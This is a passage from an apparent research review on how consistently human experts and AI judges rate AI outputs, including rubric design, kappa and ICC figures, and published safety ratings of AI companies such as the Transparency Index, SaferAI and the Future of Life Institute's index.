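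Much of the advantage may come from length, since the better answers were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, choices would favour the better answer only about 56% of the time after adjusting for length, hardly more often than rubric scores did. The comparison is rough because length may have affected the rubric scores too, and a longer legal answer may be better.

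The rubrics may also have measured something other than what made one answer better. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, the better and worse answers got the same number of points. Sadler would probably see this as experts recognising qualities that nobody wrote down, but it could equally mean that these particular rubrics were a poor match for the differences the researchers had created.

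The experiment doesn't show that lawyers agree less when they use a rubric. Without one, they didn't agree especially well. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares agreement more directly, for judgements of how images look. Five annotators all made the same choice on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical ratings to only 5.7% of images. This comparison favours choices, because matching on three possible outcomes is easier than matching on five levels. The gap was much smaller when the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 for the actual choices and 0.306 for the converted ratings.

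A rubric can also change which outputs rank highest. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used existing data in which three experts rated five AI answers to each of 50 instructions. The experts gave every answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and also checked it against yes/no questions. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was only 0.534, even though the same experts produced both. An organisation that replaces an overall score with a checklist should therefore expect some of its rankings to change, whether or not agreement changes.

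### AI raters and their match with experts

Google researchers Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes/no questions for judging AI answers about personal health. An AI model picks the questions that apply to an answer, an AI rater answers them, and a formula combines the results. An earlier method by Mallinar and colleagues also used yes/no questions, but Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that it checked only how well an answer covered the user's data.

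One experiment compared RubricsTree with an existing method that uses broader, more holistic scores. The ICC between the AI rater and a panel of six experts was 0.876 with RubricsTree and 0.291 with the existing method. Cohen's kappa was 0.787 and 0.431, respectively.

Both comparisons may make RubricsTree look better than it is. Kappa compares answers criterion by criterion, so the experts apparently answered the same yes/no questions as the AI rater. If so, the high figures show that a person and a model answer specific questions alike, but not that the model comes close to the opinion an expert would form without those questions. The panel of experts was also only "mostly" separate from the panel that wrote the questions. Each panel included a lead physician with fifteen years of experience training younger doctors, and this may well have been the same person.

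In another test in the same work, which didn't depend on the experts, the researchers gave the health system false readings, such as invented blood pressure values, and checked whether its answers then scored lower. The answers scored lower in 97% to 100% of cases with RubricsTree, depending on the type of question, and in 49% to 58% with the older method, which is close to chance. So the yes/no questions made the scores more accurate in at least this respect. They helped less when the system lacked important instructions, where RubricsTree gave a lower score in 63% to 76% of cases.

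Yes/no questions don't always bring AI raters closer to people. Huynh and colleagues edited rubrics for two AI raters, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and left the existing human scores as they were. For the AI answers to instructions, Kendall's tau with the experts was:

| What the AI rater received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale without examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall scale with three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
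| All yes/no questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each yes/no question separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |

Asking the questions separately improved the models' agreement with the experts by a large and statistically significant amount. When the models got the whole list at once, they tended to answer "yes" to everything. But even when the questions were separate, the models' answers matched the experts' answers less well than their overall scores matched the experts' overall scores. The gains from adding examples were not statistically significant here. On student essays, examples and added context helped GPT-4o in most comparisons but had mixed results for Llama.

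Splitting a judgement into parts did not consistently improve the match with people, though Huynh and colleagues had expected it to. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) gives similarly mixed examples, in which a checklist moved two AI raters closer to human scores and a third further away.

The content of the criteria seems to matter more than their number. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave seven AI raters the RubricBench pairs and changed only the rubric. Accuracy was 39% to 57% with no rubric, 47% to 60% with criteria the model generated itself, and 73% to 85% with human-written criteria. Generating more criteria hardly helped. With Gemini as the rater, two randomly chosen human-written criteria gave 75% accuracy, more than any number of generated ones.

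The AI raters also misapplied good criteria. One correctly marked both answers as failing a mandatory requirement, then chose the answer that met more of the other requirements. A rubric can prevent this by specifying which failures an answer can't offset by meeting other criteria.

Disagreement among experts limits what any of these comparisons can show. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models plan operations, a stricter scoring rule raised an AI rater's kappa with the majority of four experts from 0.46 to 0.54. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.42. The AI rater's figure is higher partly because it leaves out 26 items on which the experts split two against two. The AI rater's kappa with each individual expert averaged 0.40, about the same as the experts' average of 0.43 with each other.

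### Clarifying the clauses that AI raters dispute

If raters keep disagreeing about one clause in a rubric, the obvious remedy is to rewrite that clause. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI judges from three companies, and their experiment is the best controlled of those discussed here. They fixed nine main comparisons before the evaluation began. The procedure had four steps:

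1. An AI editor split each rubric into separate clauses, unless it already came as a list. There were 75 clauses across three datasets.
2. The five judges applied every clause to a practice set, and Han and Kim counted how often each of the ten pairs of judges gave different verdicts.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, at most five for each quality and never more than half of them. It saw the cases that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples of a clear pass and a clear fail.
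4. The judges scored new material with the old and the new rubrics.

Nobody used human scores to choose or rewrite a clause. Han and Kim compared the results with people's scores only at the end.

Longer instructions or added examples may help judges agree, whichever clauses they concern, and this could have explained any gain. Han and Kim therefore made another version of the rubric, in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from those not selected. If both versions had raised agreement equally, identifying the disputed clauses would have had no added benefit.

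The table shows alpha among the five judges and how closely their combined scores match human scores. The measure of that match differs by dataset, so the last three columns are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Alpha: original | Alpha: disputed clauses rewritten | Alpha: random clauses rewritten | Match: original | Match: disputed clauses rewritten | Match: random clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
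| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR (chat replies) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). This beat rewriting random clauses by 0.074, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses. Added examples can't explain the difference, because more of the random clauses received them (16 of 23, against 12 of 23). However, the control is imperfect because judges already agreed more on the random clauses, which left less room for improvement.

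The match with the experts did not improve. The estimated change was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely. On all three datasets, the judges matched people slightly less well after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote random ones, but none of those differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Raters could agree more without being right more often. Suppose a rubric says that a hospital must reply "promptly" to reports of chatbot errors, and the editor changes this to "within 24 hours". Raters who had argued over the word will now agree. If the hospital's doctors meant "before the end of the shift", the raters will agree on the wrong standard. Their earlier disagreement showed that the word was unclear, but not what the doctors meant by it.

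On the other two datasets, the rewrites didn't raise alpha by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had required in advance. For the medical conversations, this is weak evidence against the method, because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the items and came without examples. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so they may have read the new wording the same way. Because all the raters were AI models, the experiment can't show whether human experts would have moved closer to the right answer.

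Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with human scores or the original instructions. Another option is to drop the disputed items. They cite work on CalibratedRubric, a method that did this with the lawyers' data from JudgmentBench and brought AI raters closer to the human scores. Dropping items is risky because the disputed ones are sometimes the most important.

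Some disagreement comes simply from confusing wording. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks the user *no* follow-up questions. During preliminary checks, two AI judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of such questions, even though one had just explained why it should fail. In *MA-Bench*, both human experts and the AI rater agreed less on items where a "pass" meant a mistake was present. Rubric designers can avoid this by wording every item so that "yes" is the good answer.

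### No trial on whole deployments

No published trial appears to have asked experts to score the same whole AI deployments with and without anchors. The closest work found is *MedSkillAudit* (2026), in which two experts scored 75 "skills", add-on capabilities for AI agents that do medical research, without first calibrating their scores against anchors. Their ICC was 0.300 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.490), their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and they reached the same final verdict on 28 of the 75. *MedSkillAudit* attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of anchors, which is plausible but untested, because the experts did not rescore the skills with anchors.

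The results of the experiments on single outputs may not hold in a trial on deployments. Raters can see the whole of an AI answer, but a deployment file has gaps, and they have to decide what a missing document means. Evidence rules could therefore help more with deployments than with answers. But raters also have many more things to disagree about in a deployment, and the rules can't cover them all.

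A trial could borrow two ideas from the work on AI raters. Some experts should get equally long instructions without anchors, to separate the effect of the anchors from that of reading more guidance. The researchers should also plant known faults in some files, such as an error log with all the night-time entries removed, and check whether the scores fall. This would test accuracy as well as agreement.

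## Published ratings of AI companies and their systems

Without a trial on whole deployments, the nearest evidence comes from organisations that publish scores for AI companies and their products. Their raters work with real, incomplete files, and their methods range from yes/no questions to expert discretion. But each rating has its own raters, questions and companies, so a difference in agreement between two ratings can have several causes. Some organisations also publish too little for outsiders to calculate agreement.

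### A hundred yes/no questions and two scorers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the fullest record. For the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues searched for public information on each company. Two researchers then independently scored the company 0 or 1 on every indicator, with a source and a written justification. Although yes/no scoring loses some detail, the team chose it because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement and overlap less. When the two scorers disagreed, it was generally because one had overlooked relevant information or they had interpreted the indicator slightly differently.

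A sharper evidence rule helps scorers who interpret an indicator differently, while a scorer who overlooks a page needs a better-organised file. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing whether a better-organised file helps. It kept all 100 indicators from 2023 and the standard for each point, but asked companies to submit a report that addressed every indicator directly. The researchers expected this to make scoring less subjective, because the link between a web page and an indicator is often indirect. Yet agreement was 85.3%, almost unchanged from 85.2% in 2023.

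This is some evidence, though not strong, that better-organized files aren't enough to make experts agree. Six of the 14 companies were new, and the reports may also have contained more answers that nearly met the standard, which are harder to score than missing answers.

Wan and colleagues reported 89.4% agreement in 2025, the highest of the three editions. The researchers did not report a kappa with the agreement rate in 2024 or 2025, so the rise is hard to interpret. Companies earned far fewer points in 2025 than in 2024, and their first-round scores in 2025, before they replied, averaged about 31 out of 100. Two scorers agree by chance more often when most answers are a 0, so the lower scores alone could have raised agreement from 85% to about 87%, even if the scorers were no more consistent than in 2024.

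We can estimate the missing kappas from the average scores by assuming that both scorers awarded points at the same rate. For 2023, this method gives 0.68, close to the published 0.67.

| Edition | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Final average score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 37 | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 58 | about 0.70 (estimated) |
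| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 41 | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimated) |

So agreement probably improved in 2025, though by less than the percentages suggest. Two scorers will rarely disagree about a company that discloses nothing, and in 2025 five of the 13 companies earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. Such easy cases don't seem to explain the improvement, because their share was similar in the 2023 edition. If we assume that the scorers agreed on all of them and set them aside, agreement on the rest rises from about 83% in 2023 to 88% in 2025.

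Clearer evidence rules are a plausible cause. Earlier editions had no clear standard for deciding whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluation. The new standard requires the company to publish the code and prompts, so scorers check for specific material instead of judging quality. But Wan and colleagues replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators and also changed the list of companies, so the overall figure can't show which change mattered.

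The team could use its own records to calculate agreement separately for the nine unchanged indicators, which produced 117 scores in 2025. If agreement rose on those nine as well, more experienced scorers or companies that were easier to score would be a likelier explanation than sharper wording. If it rose only on the indicators with tighter standards, the wording would probably be the reason.

### What the two scorers have in common

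The scorers also work from a shared file, which removes a source of disagreement that raters would face if they each gathered their own information. Six companies didn't submit reports in 2025, so Wan and colleagues compiled reports for them. They also ran an AI agent on the same types of sources and compared its findings with those of the human researchers. The agent found additional information for an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found for an average of 8. The team combined the useful findings before anyone scored them.

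Without the agent, the two scorers might have agreed just as often, but their file would have lacked relevant information on 13 of 100 indicators. That information might not have changed the scores, but the 89.4% figure only measures how consistently two colleagues score a file their team has already assembled. Another team would have to find the evidence first and could easily assemble a different file.

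Both scorers also belonged to the team that developed the indicators. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that future editions might use outside scorers to make the results more reproducible, but the 2025 scorers were again team members. In the studies of medical trials, raters who had worked on the same instructions agreed well with each other but much less with outsiders. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of the Transparency Index's scorers.

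### Yes/no questions with vague wording

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a yes/no format doesn't guarantee high agreement between scorers. The study covers the 16 companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024. Its method, modelled on the Transparency Index, splits the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators. Two authors independently scored every company from its public documents.

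The two agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement but don't report a kappa. The average company earned 53% of the points, so the two would agree on about half of the scores by chance. The kappa would then be about 0.51, which is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

Wang and colleagues name the vague wording of the commitments as a core source of disagreement, along with doubts about how the commitments applied to each company and differences in how much detail companies published. They had taken the text of each indicator word for word from the White House document to stay faithful to the commitments. One commitment was to empower "trust and safety teams", which handle abuse and harmful content. For this point, they decided that a company had to identify such a team and that its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate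 resources or the authority to act. They developed conditions like these while scoring, partly in response to their own disagreements, so some of the 117 mismatches may reflect an unfinished rubric.

This is the closest comparison available between yes/no ratings with clearer and vaguer evidence rules. Both teams had two scorers work independently from public documents, and the scorers with the clearer rules agreed more, with a kappa of 0.67 in 2023 against an estimated 0.51. The comparison is still weak because the scorers and most of the questions were different, and whether a company protects children is harder to judge than whether it discloses the size of its model, even when the question is carefully worded.

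Under one scoring rule, companies earned credit for a constructive step even if other conduct contradicted it. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scorers don't have to weigh the partnerships against the encryption, so the rule probably helps them agree. But many readers would consider the encryption too important to leave out.

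Companies that make no audio or image models similarly received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. "Not applicable" would have described these cases better. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them. Then scorers wouldn't have to invent the standard afterwards.

### Scores that a second person reviews

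Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used a more detailed rubric, with 65 criteria for each of 12 companies, but didn't collect a second, independent set of scores. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team continued until disagreements were "minimal". The published account of the method doesn't include an agreement figure or the number of scores the reviewers changed.

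Review can catch inconsistencies, such as one company receiving 50% for a promise that earned another company 25%. But a reviewer who has already seen a score and the reasons for it is likely to accept some scores they wouldn't have given themselves. Because the team worked to minimize disagreement through this process, the low level of disagreement at the end doesn't show how much two people would agree if each applied the seven levels alone.

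*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure and did count the discrepancies. It covers 30 AI agents already on the market and records 45 pieces of information about each, such as its release date, its safeguards and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. Seven researchers divided these by subject, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. Of the 1,350 entries, 37 (2.7%) had discrepancies that the team needed to resolve.

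This is not 97.3% agreement between independent raters. On the Transparency Index, where neither scorer started from the other's answer, 11% to 15% of scores differed. Some of the gap between the two disagreement rates is due to the questions, because it is easier to establish a release date than whether disclosure is adequate. Staufer and colleagues had also practised together to develop detailed instructions. But part of the gap probably arises because approving an answer is easier than producing the same one from scratch.

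The Agent Index has a good rule for missing evidence. Researchers wrote "None" if they had confirmed that a feature was absent, "None found" if they had found no public information, and "Not applicable" if the question didn't fit the agent. They found no information for 227 entries, most of which would probably have received a 0 on a yes/no scale.

Both teams divided the work by subject instead of by company. This suits comparisons between companies, because the same person applies a given criterion to all of them and is equally strict with each. Comparisons between subjects are less reliable, because different people score them. In SaferAI's ratings, the best commitments of all companies combined would score 75% on governance but only 39% to 54% on the other three dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy good governance from older industries, while methods for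 analysing AI risks are still developing.

Governance was also the only dimension that the second researcher scored first, so some of the gap could be due to more generous scoring. This is less likely because a generous scorer would probably have raised the median too, and the median company got 20% on governance, compared with 16% to 21% on the other dimensions.

Because SaferAI publishes its reasons, outsiders could test its scores with fairly little work. A new rater could take a random sample of 100 scores, redo them from the policies and the checklist without seeing the original marks, and compare the results. This check would be especially useful for G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, because SaferAI helped to write G42's policy. SaferAI discloses its role, but that doesn't show whether an outsider would have given the same score.

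### Seven experts and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgment. The July edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from public sources and a company survey. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts then reads the evidence and gives each company one letter grade for each domain.

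The experts receive the same evidence and the same description of what the grades mean, but each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The grading sheets list relevant laws as background, with a note that they are not an official rubric. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall grade. Not every expert grades every domain, and the individual grades are confidential.

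The main reason for this freedom is to let experts emphasise what they consider most important. The institute also acknowledges that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. It found that Meta's written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable, but that the company had actively enforced an agreement barring a person from criticising it. An expert with this freedom can conclude that the agreement makes the policy worth much less. A formula that adds up separate scores would give Meta credit for the policy and take off a few points for the enforcement.

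Discretion can also lead experts to treat companies unevenly. The evidence for the "current harms" domain included a new indicator on military use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence contracts. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the other companies without saying so. Requiring every expert to score the indicator separately would have shown whether they did.

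The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent, but it doesn't publish the information needed to judge how serious the problem is. Suppose the experts' grades for one company in one domain typically vary by a full letter. If this is only because some experts are stricter than others, a comparison between two companies is barely affected, provided the same experts graded both. If the experts value different things, the average of seven grades has a typical error of almost 0.4 points, which is more than the difference between a C and a C+.

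Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth, because they would need the individual grades to measure agreement. Confidentiality may be justified, since some experts might be less frank if companies could see their grades. But the institute could publish an intraclass correlation for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. It could also have experts grade company policies, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades, as Alaga and colleagues proposed. Publishing the level of agreement before and after the workshop would show how much of the final consensus came from the discussion.

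### Where one rating contradicts another

A hospital choosing a supplier may find several ratings of the same company, and these can conflict even if the raters behind each one agree perfectly with one another. The table lists companies that appear in at least two of three ratings. The Future of Life Institute grades shown are only for its domain on safety policies.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety policy | Future of Life Institute: safety policy |
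|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not rated |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not rated |
| xAI | not rated | 16% | D |

The eight companies with percentage scores in both ratings average 68% on the White House commitments and 21% on SaferAI's criteria. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls them aspirational, so low scores are not surprising. But a reader who saw only one rating would get a very different impression of how the industry is doing depending on which one it was.

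The order is much more similar, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of percentages. With only eight companies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. The correlation depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both ratings put at the top, and Nvidia and Cohere, which both put at the bottom. Among the other four companies, it is about zero. Four companies are too few to prove much, but a buyer is most likely to need help with companies that are close together, and the two ratings differ on those.

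Two published ratings agree on Google DeepMind but differ by a factor of about four on Meta. SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies on their safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied ratings from six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). On average, two agencies' ratings correlated at only 0.54. The researchers sorted the agencies' hundreds of indicators into a common list of categories, which allowed them to divide the disagreement into three parts:

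- *scope*, when one agency covers a category that another leaves out;
- *measurement*, when both cover a category but score the company differently on it;
- *weight*, when they give the same category different importance in the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Anchors and evidence rules mainly address measurement, so two raters with flawless rules will still disagree if one covers research and the other doesn't.

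Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement about Meta mostly to scope. They score only the written safety policy, while other ratings also consider factors such as safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. They chose the narrower scope partly because large companies publish more and could score higher for volume. Meta does relatively well when only the policy is scored because its policy describes specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's policy relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

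IBM is a simpler case, in which two ratings differ because they cover different things. It scored 95 on the 2025 Transparency Index, the highest score in the Index's history, but only 53% on the White House commitments. These scores are compatible because a company can disclose a lot about how it built a model and still have little to show on several of its promises. Averaging them would obscure the answers to two separate questions, so a hospital should decide which question it cares about.

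Different weights could also reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating. Meta scored higher on three of the four dimensions, but Google DeepMind led on risk treatment by 27% to 20%. SaferAI weights the dimensions equally. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three shared the rest, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. A one-point gap therefore means little, but different weights can't explain why the companies are 15 points apart in AI Lab Watch's rating. No reweighting of SaferAI's four dimensions could bring Meta below 15%, its lowest score on any dimension.

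Small differences in measurement would have the same effect. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising the score on one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would more than close the gap with Meta. This is only approximate because SaferAI's weights aren't equal, but raters could easily differ on three of the 65 criteria when neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart.

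The Future of Life Institute's ratings offer a partial check on the role of scope. For its domain on safety policies, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own experts did the grading. With nearly the same scope, the five companies that have published such policies come out in the same order in both ratings, except that the institute's experts put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta. This fits the view that much of the wider disagreement comes from scope, but the test isn't clean because some companies revised their policies between the two assessments. Shared evidence also makes the ratings more alike, so their agreement counts for less than it would if each team had gathered its own evidence.

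The two ratings use different scales, so they can leave readers with opposite impressions even with the same documents. A B- sounds respectable, while 34% sounds like a failure, although both put Anthropic first among its peers. Part of the difference may be real, since the institute's experts graded a later version of Anthropic's policy. But several of them considered the newer policies weaker, particularly on promises to pause development, so the revision hardly explains the better-sounding result.

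Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*: an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to give it better scores in individual categories. AI ratings are open to the same problem because raters know which company they are scoring. At SaferAI, one researcher gave every company its first scores on three of the four dimensions. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, Anthropic leads in five of six domains. It may deserve that lead, but an expert who is impressed by its research might also judge its governance documents more favorably.

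Requiring a supporting quotation for every score limits this effect, because raters can't justify a score by a company's reputation alone. Raters could also score all companies on one criterion before moving to the next criterion. They would still see the companies' names, but it would be harder to carry an impression of a company from one answer to another.

A full breakdown of the disagreement among AI ratings would need each rating's scores by category for a common set of companies. SaferAI and the Transparency Index publish enough detail, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages for whole domains. The larger difficulty is that few AI developers appear in several ratings at once, whereas Berg and colleagues had hundreds of companies. Any estimate of how much disagreement comes from scope and how much from measurement would therefore be rough.

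## Clinicians and other specialists rating how AI systems behave

Clinicians who rate a chatbot have to judge its behaviour, such as whether its reply to a suicidal person was safe. They can rarely settle this by checking a company's documents, which is mostly what people who score AI companies do. Detailed scoring anchors might still help clinicians agree, but recent results vary widely.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

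Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, report the most discouraging result. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three psychiatrists then rated the 360 responses on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

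Each factor had five described levels, which the psychiatrists saw on screen beside the response. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, discussing the anchors and comparing practice ratings. They still agreed poorly on every factor:

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
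| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICCs for harm are low partly because the psychiatrists considered most responses fairly safe, as the averages show on both harm scales, where 5 means no harm. An ICC is bound to be low when the items are so alike, as with the AI Act requirements that nearly all got high marks. Measured in points, the psychiatrists were no further apart on severity of harm than on the other factors. Their scores lay about 0.48 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.52 across all factors.

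Disagreement also varied by topic. It was greatest for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.60 points), encourage suicidal thoughts (0.60) or encourage self-harm (0.57), and smallest for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (0.46). Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox" because they consider the safety rules for suicide clearer than the guidelines for judging ADHD responses. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

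### The boundaries scale has a gap

The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the AI's limits and whether it advises seeking professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Psychiatrist A mostly gave 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

In interviews after the scoring, C reported giving high marks only to responses that explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI", and not a professional. C considered the reminder essential because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom the user can turn to. A said it was enough that a response "doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help".

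Jafari and colleagues conclude that both views are clinically defensible, and that averaging them produces a score neither psychiatrist meant. The rubric in their appendix supports this even more strongly than they point out. In shortened form, its levels are:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives orders or poses as a licensed clinician |
| 2 | Lacks any disclaimer and oversteps by diagnosing or planning treatment |
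| 3 | Partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but slightly too directive |
| 4 | Clear statement of its role; recommends professional care when needed |
| 5 | States its limits, explains why professional evaluation is necessary and offers vetted resources |

Suppose a response recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI. Rater A gives it a 4 and Rater C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, even though the response has no disclaimer and isn't too directive.

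But the same table suggests a less philosophical cause of the disagreement, because no level fits this response. Level 2 correctly describes the missing disclaimer but also describes overstepping, which didn't happen here. Level 4 matches the referral but requires a statement of the AI's role. C scored by the disclaimer and A by the referral. C's reading is arguably more literal, since levels 3, 4 and 5 all require some kind of disclaimer or role statement. C was surprised how few responses had one, so a large share of the 360 may also have fit no level.

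Splitting the scale into two yes/no questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Raters would record whether the response says it comes from an AI and not a professional, and whether it recommends professional care when needed. A and C would probably give the same answer to the first question for nearly every response. They might still disagree about how many points to deduct for a missing disclaimer, but that would be a difference in values, which a hospital could settle once instead of 360 times.

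The gap can't explain the poor agreement on the other seven factors, although some of their anchors have similar faults. The empathy scale, for example, combines warmth with freedom from bias, so a warm but moralising response has no obvious place on it. The scale for likelihood of harm uses percentages, where a 4 means a 1–20% chance that the user acts on harmful content, but raters have to guess how a person they have never met would behave. As Psychiatrist B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A short description of the user would probably remove some of this disagreement without requiring raters to change their clinical outlook.

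### Disagreement as information or as error

Jafari and colleagues want organisations to preserve such disagreement instead of averaging the scores. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before scoring, that researchers report agreement for each factor, and that a person review the most disputed responses more closely. They doubt that more calibration would help, because it could make experts conform and discussion can't reveal a correct answer where none exists.

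Jafari and colleagues have good evidence that the psychiatrists differed systematically. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. This shows that A was more lenient, but raters in every field differ in leniency, whether or not they hold different philosophies. On boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Differences in severity alone can produce a negative alpha, as with the hospital's three chatbots. The ICC for the same scores was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists did not, on the whole, rank the responses in opposite orders.

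One argument for a coherent outlook relies on a misreading of the rubric. Jafari and colleagues state that C found the responses both the most harmful and the least adequate, and that these judgements fit together. But a 5 on the harm scales means no harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C rated the responses safer than the other psychiatrists did. C may well have thought them harmless but not good enough, which would also be a coherent view.

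B's scores for empathy and for boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B may have recorded one overall impression twice rather than judging each separately.

The study's design makes the explanation from the interviews hard to confirm. Only one clinician represented each clinical approach, so the effect of the approach can't be separated from that person's habits. Nobody scored a response twice, so stable differences can't be told apart from one-off errors. The interviews came after the scoring, so the clinicians could easily have found principles to explain scores they gave by habit. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists with each approach, have them state it in advance, and check whether it predicts their scores on new responses. The explanation would be much more convincing if most of those who emphasise cultural context penalised missing disclaimers and most of the others did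 not.

The study also had no group that scored without anchors. It therefore shows that anchors and a calibration session can be insufficient, but not that they had no effect, since agreement might have been even lower without them.

Keeping the individual scores is sound advice whether raters differ because of errors or because of values, since investigating which it is requires the separate scores. An average of several raters is better than one rater's score if the differences are errors, but it can mislead if they are differences in values, as it does on boundaries.

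### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

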